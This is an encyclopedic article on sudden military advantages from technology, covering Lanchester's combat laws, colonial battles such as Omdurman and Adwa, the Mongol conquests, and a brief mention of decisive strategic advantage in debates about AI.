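# Sudden military advantage from technology: historical cases from the Mongols to AI

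## What counts as a sudden military advantage

A sudden military advantage is a gain in military power that arrives faster than rivals can copy or counter it. Military historians and students of international politics use the idea to explain how small attackers have defeated much larger states. Large, rich states usually have the means to crush small ones, yet several times a modest difference in equipment or technique has come just before the fall of a state far larger than its attacker. Mounted archers from the steppe took China and Persia in the thirteenth century. In the sixteenth, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each set out with no more than a few hundred Spaniards and brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. The United States alone held the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but that advantage did not lead to conquest. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now draw on these cases,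 some of them to argue that one government or company could pull far ahead of everyone else.

### Three tests

A technological edge is a difference in equipment or technique that lets one side do something in war that the other cannot do as well, or at all. Many edges bring no sudden advantage. An episode counts only if an observer can name the technical difference, the gain is larger than expected from numbers and wealth, and it comes before rivals adjust.

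The difference is sometimes easy to name. The English longbow, a yew bow about six feet long, outranged the weapons facing it and pierced a horseman's armour more readily, according to Andrew Krepinevich's *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994). The difference is harder to name in the fall of France in 1940, because British and French armoured forces roughly matched the German ones in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. Between the wars, the Germans had worked out how to use all of these together and built divisions for the purpose, and France fell in six weeks. This difference in technique passes the test because other armies could learn the method, and did within a few years. A commander's personal flair would not pass, because nobody can copy it and it is lost when the commander dies.

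Judging what numbers and wealth "predict" requires a measure of national power, and the usual measures are poor. In *Military Power*, Biddle (2006; first published 2004) reports that they predict military outcomes no better than coin flips. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley partly blames the use of gross totals such as population and GDP, and proposes subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets before comparing it with another. A win alone by the smaller side is weak evidence of a sudden advantage, because predictions no better than coin flips would be wrong half the time even without a new weapon. The episodes worth explaining are those where the margin is enormous or the same small force wins repeatedly.

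For the test of timing, an advantage usually begins when the weapon works and its owner has enough of it, not when it is invented. Cannon appeared in significant numbers on European battlefields in the early fourteenth century but did not regularly bring down cities until the 1420s, almost a hundred years later. The advantage ends when a rival has the same weapon or an answer to it. Germany took about four years even to begin doing either after Britain introduced the battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906.

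### Wealth, skill and weapons

A state that wins because its large population can replace its losses has no sudden advantage, whatever weapons it uses. Neither does an army that wins because its general chose a better position. Shawn Woodford's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power* (The Dupuy Institute, 2016) summarises Biddle's division of theories of victory into three groups, which explain it by numerical preponderance, by technology, or by force employment, meaning tactics, doctrine, skill and leadership. Biddle objected that all three explanations are plausible but none has been proven. Nobody has found data to support even the old staff officers' rule that an attacker needs three men for each defender.

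Money, weapons and skill are hard to assess separately because they affect one another. By 1442 the French crown was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on older kinds of equipment, and in Krepinevich's account the richer kings used their guns to subdue weaker neighbours, whose revenues then paid for more guns. Weapons also affect the size of armies. Foot soldiers with bows and pikes cost far less to equip and train than armoured horsemen, so little Flanders could field a larger army at Courtrai in 1302 than the whole kingdom of France. Anyone who compared only the size of the two armies would credit the victory to numbers and miss the change in technique that had produced them. The value of a weapon in battle also depends on the skill of the army using it. Biddle's example is the Iraqi army of 1991, which was well equipped but badly handled, so judging it by its tanks would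 overstate its strength.

Military advantage is hard to estimate even with modern data. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American experts used computer models, historical analogy and professional judgment to forecast American casualties for Congress. Biddle found that the closest estimate was more than double the true count, the next best was six times too high, and some official projections were off by a factor of over 200. Historians of the thirteenth century have to estimate advantage by working backwards from accounts in chronicles.

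People tend to credit a weapon with a string of victories because it was present at all of them, as with the English longbow. *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs* (DeVries, 1997) describes a belief that most historians have held since at least the sixteenth century, that the longbow won the battles of Halidon Hill, Crécy, Poitiers and Agincourt. But these victories cannot show whether the bow, the number of archers or the tactics was responsible. Edward I had already taken more than 10,000 archers to Scotland in 1298, three for every mounted man-at-arms, and English commanders had learned to post dismounted men-at-arms beside their archers.

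### From weapon to lasting control

Winning a battle is an early step. A weapon can lead to victory in battle, victory to conquest, and conquest to lasting control, but history has examples of failure at each step.

American air crews in Vietnam carried the Sparrow, a guided air-to-air missile that should have given them control of the air, but the missile had faults and the crews had trouble using it well (Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer, *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, 2020). The new weapon therefore did not bring the expected success in battle. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly five hundred British tanks broke the German line on a twelve-kilometre front within hours, but the British had made no plans to exploit so quick a breakthrough, and it led to no conquest. In 2003 the United States and its allies overthrew the government of Iraq in three weeks but did not gain secure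 control of the country, where they faced an insurgency that the same precision weapons did little to end.

If an army had a hypothetical 70% chance of getting through each of these three steps, and the steps were independent, it would reach lasting control about one time in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Strong evidence that a weapon helps an army win battles is therefore much weaker evidence that it leads to lasting control.

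Diffusion and countermeasures both erode a military advantage over time. Diffusion is the spread of a weapon or method from its first user to others. A countermeasure is a weapon, fortification or tactic that an opponent adopts to cancel the advantage without necessarily copying it. Countering an advantage often costs less than copying it. Michael Horowitz observes in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that most countries worried about aircraft carriers have bought submarines and anti-ship missiles and have never tried to build a carrier fleet.

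Either process can occur at any stage. Troops who take cover and spread out reduce a new gun's effect before it decides the battle. The low, thick-walled fortresses that Italian engineers developed in the sixteenth century could hold out for months or years, so an army that won in the field still did not control the country. Napoleon conquered much of Europe, and the other powers needed at least a decade to fight him on even terms. John Morris writes for the Modern War Institute that they eventually adopted many of the French methods, allied against him and restored the old balance of power.

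### How long leads last

Most students of the subject think military leads are short. Overy (2024), reviewing Krepinevich's *The Origins of Victory* (2023) in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, describes military affairs over millennia as a game of "catch-up" in which one state finds a better weapon or way of fighting, wins for a while, and loses the advantage once its rivals adopt something similar. Germany won in Poland, France and the Balkans by combining aircraft and armour, but by the end of the Second World War the Allies were fighting the same way with far more machines. HMS *Dreadnought* reinforced a British navy that was already the strongest, but the only major battle between dreadnought fleets, at Jutland in 1916, settled little.

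Overy's most telling case is the American lead in precision-guided weapons. In 1991 about a tenth of American bombs and missiles were precision-guided, but they did some 85 percent of the damage. By the 2003 war the guided share had reached 60 percent. The United States had no rival of comparable strength at the time, yet it could not turn this lead into a position that nobody would challenge. China and Russia began to catch up almost at once, and Overy calls the remaining gap "slender at best". Tattar goes further in *Innovation and Adaptation in War*, arguing that an armed force may do better to stay flexible than to stake everything on a large innovation, because others so soon imitate or counter a successful method. An article on the book in The Signal (2025) gives the example of drones in Ukraine, which both armies now have.

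Krepinevich agrees that monopolies have become fleeting but adds that they are "real and often decisive in war". The two views are more compatible than they first appear. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States caught up with German methods because they were still fighting when they learned the lesson, whereas France had already been defeated. Overy's modern examples all come from contests among industrial powers, most of which had enough territory or surrounding sea to survive the first blow. The finding that leads are temporary is solid for such rivals, but we can infer much less from it about a state that falls in its first campaign, because that state never gets the chance to catch up.

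### Military revolution and decisive strategic advantage

Writers often treat a sudden advantage and a military revolution as the same thing. The historian Michael Roberts introduced the term "military revolution" in the 1950s. He argued that the tactical reforms of the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus in the seventeenth century opened new strategic possibilities that required large standing armies, and that states then had to develop institutions to supply and oversee those armies. MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray, whose definitions Morris sets out, similarly hold that a military revolution fundamentally changes societies and states, whereas a "revolution in military affairs" changes only the armed forces. They count five military revolutions in the West since about 1618. Krepinevich requires only a very large rise in fighting power, often tenfold or more, from new technology combined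 with new methods and organisation, and finds as many as ten since the fourteenth century. Overy's definition is looser still and includes the Macedonian infantry of Alexander the Great.

The term "military revolution" is more useful in its narrower sense of a change in the means of war that also changes armies and the states that pay for them. Such a change can be gradual and need not favour any particular side. The shift from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships, for example, took roughly half a century. France led early on, but Britain had more money and overtook it.

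A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, which no state has yet done. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, adds two refinements. The lead is relative to its time, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from every attack that others can mount now or later.

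### The selection problem

Nearly all the episodes people remember as sudden military advantages are victories, which makes them misleading evidence. A planner wants to know how often conquest follows when one side gains an edge. A list of famous conquests can only show how often the conquerors had an edge, and the two proportions may be very different. Suppose a hundred armies go to war with a new weapon and five of them win empires by it. A historian who studies only those five will find a new weapon behind every conquest and miss the ninety-five armies that had one and won no empire.

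The count therefore has to include failures, starting with weapons that never worked as their backers hoped. Herbert Lin gives several American examples in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026). The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, and cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. The Airborne Laser, mounted on a modified 747 to destroy missiles, went into storage in 2011, though a Secretary of the Air Force had thought it might rank with the atomic bomb. Russia has fired hypersonic missiles in Ukraine, but the defenders have intercepted many, and the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. War on the Rocks lists older failures, including the US Navy's flying aircraft carriers of the 1930s, nuclear-powered bombers,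 and the "Caspian Sea monster", a huge Soviet craft that skimmed just above the water.

Some weapons and methods worked but did not bring lasting conquest. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 was devastating but ended in defeat. Germany also pioneered guided weapons, rockets and cruise missiles during the same war, but gained nothing from them. Japan built first-rate naval aviation on an economy less than a fifth the size of America's, and perhaps only a tenth. It dominated the opening months of the Pacific war before America's larger economy turned the war against it. Regens and colleagues surveyed the century after 1914 and concluded that new weapons have usually disrupted the status quo for a time and have rarely transformed it.

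These lists are also biased. Lin chose programmes that officials and contractors had praised extravagantly, and the rail gun never reached a battlefield, so his evidence bears more on forecasts than on weapons in use. Regens and colleagues work from well-known wars and do not tally every new weapon with its outcome. A proper count would also need to include conquests that were not preceded by new technology. Without such a count, nobody can calculate how often a military advantage leads to an empire, and individual cases have to be examined one causal step at a time.

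The main cases are below, in chronological order. The list includes the battleship Dreadnought and the atomic monopoly partly because neither brought its owner any territory.

| Dates | Case | Edge in question |
|---|---|---|
| 1206–1279 | Mongol conquests | Mounted archery |
| 1420s–1500s | Siege cannon in Europe | Guns against high stone walls |
| 1498–1515 | Portuguese in the Indian Ocean | Sailing ships with heavy guns |
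| 1519–1521 | Cortés in Mexico | Steel, horses and firearms |
| 1532–1533 | Pizarro in Peru | Steel, horses and firearms |
| 1810s–1830s | Musket Wars in New Zealand | Muskets |
| 1906–1910 | HMS Dreadnought | Turbine-driven battleship with all big guns |
| 1940 | German defeat of France | Tanks, aircraft and radio used together |
| 1945–1949 | American nuclear monopoly | Atomic bomb |

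## How a better weapon produces a one-sided battle

A better weapon makes a battle one-sided when it allows an army to inflict losses that the enemy cannot match. The advantage may come from longer range, faster fire, or faster movement, which lets an army choose when to fight. Numbers also matter, because a large force can lose many soldiers and still have enough left to win.

### Range, rate of fire and speed

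Range matters most against an enemy who has to come close to do harm. Spearmen jogging at three metres a second need five minutes to cross the last 900 metres to a line of riflemen, and they cannot hurt anyone until they get there. Suppose 1,000 riflemen each fire ten rounds a minute and one bullet in a hundred hits a man. They will hit 500 attackers before the spearmen reach the line (1,000 × 10 × 5 × 0.01). American tank crews had the same kind of advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, when they fired on Iraqi tanks from distances at which the Iraqis could not effectively fire back.

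The same calculation applies to rate of fire. Doubling it doubles the attackers' losses, as does doubling the range, so a rifle with twice the range and twice the rate of fire hits four times as many men. Late nineteenth-century armies gained in both. The British Lee-Metford rifle had a magazine, so soldiers did not have to load every bullet by hand, and its cordite cartridges gave off little smoke. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Omdurman*, the reduced smoke let riflemen see their targets after the first few rounds without revealing their own position. The Maxim gun, a machine gun invented in 1884, used its recoil to reload and could fire up to 600 rounds a minute.

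Speed helps less directly, by letting an army attack one part of the enemy before the rest arrives, or keep away from a stronger opponent until conditions suit it. The mounted archers of the steppe combined speed with range. The Boers, farmers of Dutch descent who fought the British in South Africa from 1899 to 1902, had fewer Maxim guns than their enemy, but they could gather quickly and engage at close quarters when they saw a chance. Bellany gives this as a reason for Britain's early trouble in that war in *Fighting Asymmetric Wars*.

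### Lanchester's laws

In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published articles working out how a force's numbers and weapons combine in battle, and he turned them into a book in 1916. His equations, now known as Lanchester's laws, cover two kinds of fighting.

In hand-to-hand combat a soldier usually faces one opponent at a time, however many others are waiting behind, so the battle is a series of duels. If one side wins five duels for each one it loses, it kills five men for every man it loses, whatever the size of the armies. This is the linear law, under which an army's fighting strength is its numbers multiplied by the quality of each soldier. It also fits artillery firing blindly into an area, because a larger force has more guns but also gives the enemy's shells more men to hit.

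Aimed fire is different, because many soldiers can shoot at the same man. A side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting and how effective each one is. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers still fighting on the two sides at time t. Let α be the number of B's soldiers that one soldier of A puts out of action per unit of time, and let β be the number of A's soldiers that one soldier of B puts out of action. The rates of loss are:

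dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives dA/dB = βB/(αA), or αA dA = βB dB. Integrating both sides gives the square law:

αA² − βB² = constant

The left side keeps its starting value throughout the battle. If that value is positive, A can never reach zero while B still has soldiers, so A wins. An army's fighting strength is therefore the quality of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers.

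If 1,000 soldiers fight 2,000 and each is five times as effective as an enemy soldier, then α = 5 and β = 1. The smaller army has a strength of 5 × 1,000² = 5,000,000, and the larger has 2,000² = 4,000,000. The difference of 1,000,000 stays constant during the battle, so when the larger army is wiped out, 5A² = 1,000,000. The smaller army therefore wins with about 447 soldiers left (A), having lost more than half its force.

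By the same equation, an army with half the enemy's numbers has a quarter of the enemy's strength at equal quality, so it needs four times the quality to break even. With a third of the numbers, it needs nine times the quality. The table shows the result for the same two armies at other levels of quality, if both fight to the end.

| Quality of the 1,000, relative to the 2,000 | Aimed fire (square law) | Hand-to-hand or unaimed fire (linear law) |
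|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2,000 win, 1,732 left | 2,000 win, 1,000 left |
| 2 times | 2,000 win, 1,414 left | Both destroyed |
| 3 times | 2,000 win, 1,000 left | 1,000 win, 333 left |
| 4 times | Both destroyed | 1,000 win, 500 left |
| 5 times | 1,000 win, 447 left | 1,000 win, 600 left |
| 10 times | 1,000 win, 775 left | 1,000 win, 800 left |

Under the square law, raising the smaller army's quality from three times its enemy's to five times means that it annihilates the enemy instead of being annihilated. A modest improvement in a weapon can therefore have an enormous effect when the two sides are nearly evenly matched, and almost none when one side is much stronger.

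Dividing the enemy can help an army as much as improving its weapons. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay 2005) describes an army half the size of its enemy whose soldiers are each three times as effective. It would lose to the whole enemy force at once, but if it can fight the enemy in two equal halves, one after the other, it wins and keeps nearly 60 percent of its soldiers. Speed of movement is valuable for this reason, even though it doesn't make any weapon deadlier.

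The laws also imply that the better-armed side should keep its distance and the worse-armed side should close in. Bellany supposes that a machine-gunner can hit 25 times as many targets as a rifleman. Under aimed fire, it still takes 200 machine-gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen. When 200 gunners face 1,000 rifles, five riflemen can aim at each gunner, so he survives a fifth as long as the rifleman he replaced and does only five times the damage. At ranges too long for aiming at individuals, the riflemen can't concentrate their fire this way, and 40 gunners are enough.

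Lanchester gave an extreme example, in which 1,200 riflemen face 100 machine-gunners whose guns are each worth 16 rifles. The riflemen must lose a long-range exchange. But if they rush forward and lose half their number on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 360,000 against the gunners' 160,000, and they win. Keeping the enemy at a distance has drawbacks, however. Bellany, writing about the war in Afghanistan that began in 2001, observes that long-range fighting uses a lot of ammunition, rarely brings a clear decision and makes it easier to kill civilians by mistake.

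MacKay describes one situation in which the square law may not apply to a small, far better-armed force, even though everyone aims. A dense crowd of enemies gives the force more targets than it can shoot at, while most of the crowd cannot use their own weapons against it. At least early on, the battle then follows something closer to the linear law, in which quality counts for as much as numbers.

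### Omdurman

The battle of Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, was very close to this situation. Herbert Kitchener commanded 8,200 British soldiers and 17,600 Egyptians and Sudanese. The Mahdists, whose Islamic state had ruled Sudan since the 1880s, had between 35,000 and 50,000 men on the field, most of them carrying spears, swords or outdated rifles, according to EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman*. Kitchener had Lee-Metford rifles, Maxim machine guns, 52 quick-firing field guns and gunboats on the Nile. His infantry waited behind a thorn barricade and trenches, facing a wide, flat plain.

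The artillery opened fire at about 2,750 metres. Winston Churchill, then a young cavalry officer, rode over the field three days later, and his description, reprinted by the International Churchill Society (2014), shows how the pattern of deaths changed with range. Far out, men had fallen in groups of five or six to each shell. Rifle fire had begun to take effect about 1,000 yards from the barricade, and from there the dead lay evenly across the ground. The first frontal attack cost the Mahdists around 4,000 casualties, and none of the attackers came within 50 metres of the British trenches. Some Mahdists seem not to have known the new weapons' range. In another passage, published by Fordham University, Churchill describes Mahdist horsemen riding up casually to look at the British cavalry, and carbine fire bringing two of them down at 800 yards.

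By the end of the day Kitchener's army had 47 or 48 dead and about 400 wounded. Estimates of the Mahdist dead run from 10,000 to 12,000, with another 13,000 wounded and 5,000 taken prisoner by one count. Under the square law, counting the wounded and assuming 50,000 Mahdists, losses like these would require each of Kitchener's soldiers to be about 85 times as effective as an opponent. That ratio is far larger than any difference in quality between the rifles, mainly because most of the Mahdists never got close enough to use their weapons.

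The 21st Lancers' losses support this explanation. About 350 of them charged what looked like a few hundred men and rode into about 2,000 more hidden in a gully. The regiment had 70 men killed or wounded in the hand-to-hand fight, the highest loss of any British regiment that day according to Art UK's *Charge of the 21st Lancers at Omdurman, 2 September 1898*. The Lancers made up a little over one percent of Kitchener's army but suffered about 15 percent of its casualties. The camel troops nearly met a similar fate because they were slower than the Mahdists chasing them, and gunboats had to drive the pursuers off.

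### Isandlwana and Adwa

Other colonial armies had good rifles and lost. On 22 January 1879 about 20,000 Zulus, most of them with spears and shields, attacked a British camp at Isandlwana in southern Africa. The camp had about 1,800 defenders, roughly half of them British regulars with the Martini-Henry, a single-shot breech-loading rifle accurate to several hundred metres. The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had left before dawn with about half of his column to look for the Zulu army. The troops he left behind built no barricade and formed a thin line well in front of the tents. While the Zulu centre held the defenders' attention, two wings ran around the ends of the line. More than 1,300 of the defenders died. The rifles did a great deal of damage, and the Zulus lost at least 1,000 men, but each regular would have had to stop about twenty attackers before they reached him.

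Historians still argue over whether the firing line at Isandlwana ran short of ammunition, but its position certainly mattered. That same afternoon and night, about 150 men with the same rifle held the nearby mission station of Rorke's Drift against 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus and lost 17 dead. They fought from behind walls of grain bags and biscuit boxes, which held the attackers up at point-blank range and left no open flank.

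At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, the technical difference was small. Some 17,000 Italian and Eritrean soldiers with breech-loading rifles and 56 guns attacked an Ethiopian army of perhaps 100,000. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern weapons, some of them from Italy, and he had artillery and firearms for most of his soldiers. Under the square law, the Italians, outnumbered nearly six to one, needed soldiers about 35 times as effective to break even, and they had nothing like that advantage. Their brigades also advanced by night through mountains with a poor map, lost touch with one another, and met the Ethiopians separately, which is the most damaging mistake an army can make under the square law. Around 6,000 or more of the Italian force died, the Ethiopians captured some 3,000, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

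### How the laws fare against data

Lanchester's laws explain these battles well in hindsight, but testing them properly requires daily figures for both armies' strength and losses, and such records are rare. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) counts over 700 theoretical developments of Lanchester's equations but no successful validation for complex land battles.

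The best-known success of the square law is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, where American forces took a small Japanese island after five weeks of fighting. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) used the law to calculate how many Americans should still have been in action each day, and the results agreed with the actual record. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the work with modern methods and found that Engel's version had an R² of 0.994, where 1 means the equation matches the data perfectly.

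In Engel's equations, each Japanese soldier caused casualties about five times as fast as each American did, which is plausible for men firing from caves and bunkers. The Japanese still lost because they had 21,500 men against an initial landing force of 54,000. To hold even that force, each Japanese soldier would have had to cause casualties more than six times as fast as each American, and another 19,000 Americans arrived later.

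The fit is less impressive than it looks. Nobody recorded daily Japanese losses, so Engel knew only how many Japanese troops there were at the start and that almost none were left at the end. Stymfal found that the linear law scored 0.90 on the same data, and that the logarithmic law, under which an army's losses depend only on its own size, scored 0.94. American numbers fell fairly smoothly, and several quite different equations can fit a smooth curve. When Stymfal calculated Japanese effectiveness separately for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall, although the square law assumes that it stays constant.

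Researchers later obtained detailed daily records of both sides in two larger battles of the Second World War, the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944–45 and the battle of Kursk in 1943. The square law fitted neither battle well. Bracken's 1995 analysis of the Ardennes favoured the linear law, but Fricker, who used data from the whole campaign and added air sorties, concluded in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) that neither law fitted. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Lucas and Turkes found that none of the three laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently beat the others, with R² values around 0.1 for Kursk and no better than about 0.3 for the Ardennes.

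Lucas and Dinges got better fits in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004) by counting only the troops who fought at Kursk on each day. The linear law then scored 0.62 and the square law 0.29. When they split the battle into four phases, such as the attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal, every law scored about 0.8. But using the average loss in each phase, without any Lanchester equation, also scored 0.8. Whether an army was attacking, defending or retreating evidently mattered more than the exact form of the equation.

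Pincombe and colleagues found a likely source of the trouble in the ammunition records from Kursk. Soviet losses closely tracked the amount of German small-arms fire multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers exposed to it, much as the linear law would suggest. But for most of the battle, the amount of German fire was unrelated to the number of German soldiers. The equations use the number of soldiers to represent the amount of fire, which was a poor approximation at Kursk. Kirkpatrick (2021) reached a compatible result for the American Civil War, where the ratio of losses depended on how many soldiers each side effectively engaged.

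MacKay expects a poor fit, because the equations describe continuous slaughter without tactics, while the battles with good records tend to be made up of many small engagements. That is a fair defence of the laws as a way of reasoning, but they are much less useful for forecasting, since nobody knows beforehand how effective each soldier will be or how many will get to fire.

### What the equations leave out

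Lanchester's equations leave out terrain, though it often limits how many soldiers can fight. At Iwo Jima the Americans had to split their force for the first four days to capture a mountain at the southern end of the island. Under the square law, splitting a force is a serious weakness, but Stymfal judges that it did no harm here because the northern front was too narrow for the extra men to help.

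The equations also assume that both armies fight until one has nobody left. Most armies retreat, scatter or surrender long before that, and how soon they do so depends on morale. An army that panics after losing a tenth of its men can lose to an opponent with much lower calculated fighting strength. The Japanese garrison on Iwo Jima was unusual in fighting almost to the last man, which may be one reason the square law seemed to work there.

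Supply matters both before and during a battle. Kitchener took more than two years to advance up the Nile, and his engineers built a railway across the desert to carry the army's food and ammunition. At Adwa both armies were running out of food. The Italian government was pressing its general, Oreste Baratieri, for a victory, and he attacked even though Menelik might have had to withdraw within days.

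## Mounted archers and the Mongol conquests

The Mongols were strong in supply and in choosing when to fight, two things that Lanchester's equations leave out. In 1206 the tribes of the Mongolian steppe accepted Chinggis Khan (often spelled Genghis Khan) as their sole ruler. By 1279 his descendants controlled all of China and lands as far west as the Black Sea, the largest continuous land empire in history. The conquests depended on mounted archers, who could shoot from a moving horse and ride away before anyone caught them. These archers are the familiar explanation for the Mongols' success, but mounted archers had existed for some two thousand years before the conquests began.

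### The parts of the army

The Mongols' main weapon was the composite bow. Its makers combined layers of wood, horn or bamboo and strung it against its natural curve, so a bow short enough to use on horseback could still shoot hard. May, in *The Chinggis Exchange*, puts its range at well over 300 metres, although archers usually shot from much closer to pierce armour. World History Encyclopedia gives it twice the range of rival bows, but that cannot have been true of other steppe peoples' bows, which were similar. Stirrups and a high wooden saddle held the rider steady enough to shoot in any direction, including behind him. Each man carried about sixty arrows.

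Estimates of how many horses each rider took on campaign differ widely. May gives three to five, while World History Encyclopedia gives up to sixteen spares. For 10,000 riders, the total would range from 30,000 to 170,000 horses. Mongolian horses lived on grass, so the army did not need to carry much fodder, but it had to keep moving to fresh pasture. The horses were weaker and slower than the grain-fed horses of farming countries but had more endurance, and cavalry could cover 95 to 120 kilometres in a day.

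Mongol children learned to ride, hunt and shoot in competitions, and every man from fourteen to sixty owed military service. Mongols got much of their training from herding and hunting, whereas a farming state had to take men off the land and train them for years to get similar cavalry.

Chinggis Khan organised these men into units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand. An officer at any level gave orders to about ten subordinates, so a general could split an army and reassemble it quickly. Steppe armies had been organised in tens for centuries, but Chinggis promoted commanders for merit instead of seniority in their clan, and he punished desertion or retreat without orders with death. The largest unit, the tümen, often had far fewer than its nominal ten thousand men, so multiplying the number of units by their official size overstates the size of the army.

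Scouts rode up to 110 kilometres ahead of the main columns and to either side. Before a campaign, merchants and other spies reported on roads, garrisons and quarrels among the enemy's leaders. Zambri (2017), in *Why Chinghis Khan Matters*, calls this intelligence network the decisive Mongol advantage. The network clearly helped widely separated columns meet on schedule, but Zambri relies heavily on popular histories and does not compare Mongol intelligence with that of their enemies.

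The Mongols tried to do damage from a distance. In an attack called the *shi'uchi*, or chisel, riders advanced in waves, shot several arrows, released the last one 40 to 50 metres from the enemy and wheeled back to their own lines. At that distance an arrow could pierce armour, but the archer still had time to turn before a counter-charge reached him. By changing horses, the Mongols could repeat the attack for hours. They also shot high into an area without aiming at individuals. This is the unaimed fire of Lanchester's linear law, under which being outnumbered hurts skilled archers less.

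A feigned retreat drew the enemy into a chase, in which the faster riders pulled ahead of the slower ones. Under Lanchester's square law, 1,000 archers would lose to 2,000 opponents of equal quality fighting together. But if the chase strung those opponents out into eight groups of 250, the archers could beat each group in turn and have about 707 men left (√(1,000² − 8 × 250²)).

The Mongols practised encirclement in a great hunt called the *nerge*, in which riders formed a ring many kilometres wide around wild game and slowly tightened it. In war they sometimes left a gap in the ring, because soldiers who saw a way out broke formation and often threw away their weapons to run faster.

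Mongol armies included heavy cavalry with lances as well as light mounted archers. The heavy cavalry stood in the front lines, and the archers rode forward through the gaps to shoot. A heavy reserve charged once the enemy had weakened. For sieges, the Mongols relied largely on Chinese and Muslim engineers, some conscripts and others volunteers. Gürer traces this expertise to the early wars against Western Xia and the Jin dynasty, two states in what is now northern China, where the Mongols learned to besiege cities and acquired their first foreign specialists.

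### Khwarazm, 1219–1221

The Khwarazmian Empire covered much of Central Asia and Iran, but its ruler, Shah Muhammad II, had only recently acquired a good part of it. In 1218 his governor at Otrar, on the eastern frontier, seized a Mongol trade caravan and executed the merchants. The Shah refused to punish him and killed a Mongol envoy. Chinggis Khan left a small army to continue his war against the Jin and in late summer 1219 assembled the rest on the upper Irtysh River. Zambri puts the march from there at 1,300 miles (about 2,100 kilometres), across mountains and desert.

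Muhammad distrusted most of his commanders and did not want to risk an open battle, so he divided his troops among his main cities. One Mongol force besieged Otrar, which held out for months until a defector opened a gate. Meanwhile, Chinggis and his youngest son, Tolui, took perhaps 50,000 men around the frontier fortresses and across about 480 kilometres of desert. In February 1220 they appeared outside Bukhara, deep inside the empire. Bukhara fell that month and Samarkand in March.

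May explains why the Mongols often took smaller towns before a large city. Refugees crowded into the city, ate its food and frightened the garrison with their stories. Prisoners from the captured towns worked the siege engines or walked in front of the Mongol troops as human shields. The Mongols offered each city a choice between surrender and massacre, and let a few survivors escape to spread the news so that other cities would give up without a fight.

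A separate force chased the Shah to keep him from rallying his armies, and he died on an island in the Caspian Sea. Merv, one of the largest cities in the world, fell in April 1221. The Shah's son, Jalal al-Din, defeated a Mongol army at Parwan in Afghanistan that September, but Chinggis destroyed Jalal al-Din's army on the Indus a few months later. The Mongols could lose a battle, but by the time they lost at Parwan, most cities in the Shah's empire had fallen, and Jalal al-Din had no secure base from which to follow up his victory.

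### Hungary, 1241

In 1235 the Mongol leaders decided to send an army west under Batu, a grandson of Chinggis. It attacked the Rus' principalities from 1237 and took Kiev in December 1240. In early 1241 it divided to enter central Europe by several routes. The main force broke through the Verecke Pass in the Carpathian mountains around 12 March. Three days later, Mongol raiders reached the Danube near Pest, more than 300 kilometres away. On 9 April the northern army defeated the Poles at Legnica. Two days later, nearly 500 kilometres to the south-east, Batu fought King Béla IV of Hungary at Mohi (also spelled Muhi).

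Béla had camped near the river Sajó inside a ring of wagons. During the night his troops, including crossbowmen, beat a Mongol force that was crossing the bridge. At dawn Batu used seven stone-throwers to clear the guards from the bridge, while his general Subutai built another bridge further south. Batu's men suffered heavily on the far bank, and he considered withdrawing, but Subutai refused. The Mongols then surrounded the camp, bombarded it and left a gap in their line. They caught and killed most of the Hungarians who fled through the gap.

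*The Hungarian View of the Battle of Muhi* (Szabo, 2020) attributes the Mongol victory to discipline, experience and command. Mongol officers could make men fight on after serious losses and had rested units to send in, while Hungarian knights began to ignore orders and leave. Szabo rejects the view of many historians that Hungary lost because its Western-style knights could not adapt to steppe tactics. Most of the troops from Hungary's counties were still mounted archers, and Béla knew some of the Mongols' methods. He had forbidden his men to chase the raiders around Pest, and he posted a thousand soldiers every night to guard the camp.

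Mohi comes closer than most battles to a case where both sides had bows and horses, so it is strong evidence that some other difference between them decided the outcome. However, clergymen wrote the two most detailed accounts, and both had reasons to dwell on bad leadership. One of them, Thomas of Split, was hostile to Béla.

### How large were the armies?

Chroniclers gave enormous figures for both campaigns. One Persian historian put the garrison of Otrar alone at 20,000 men and another put it at 60,000, whereas modern estimates run from 5,000 to 15,000. Modern estimates of whole armies also vary so much that historians disagree about which side was larger.

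| Army | Highest medieval figure | Range of modern estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mongols in Khwarazm | 800,000 | 75,000–200,000 |
| Khwarazmians | 400,000 | 40,000–200,000 |
| Mongols at Mohi | 500,000 (whole invasion) | 20,000–70,000 |
| Hungarians at Mohi | 400,000 | 10,000–80,000 |

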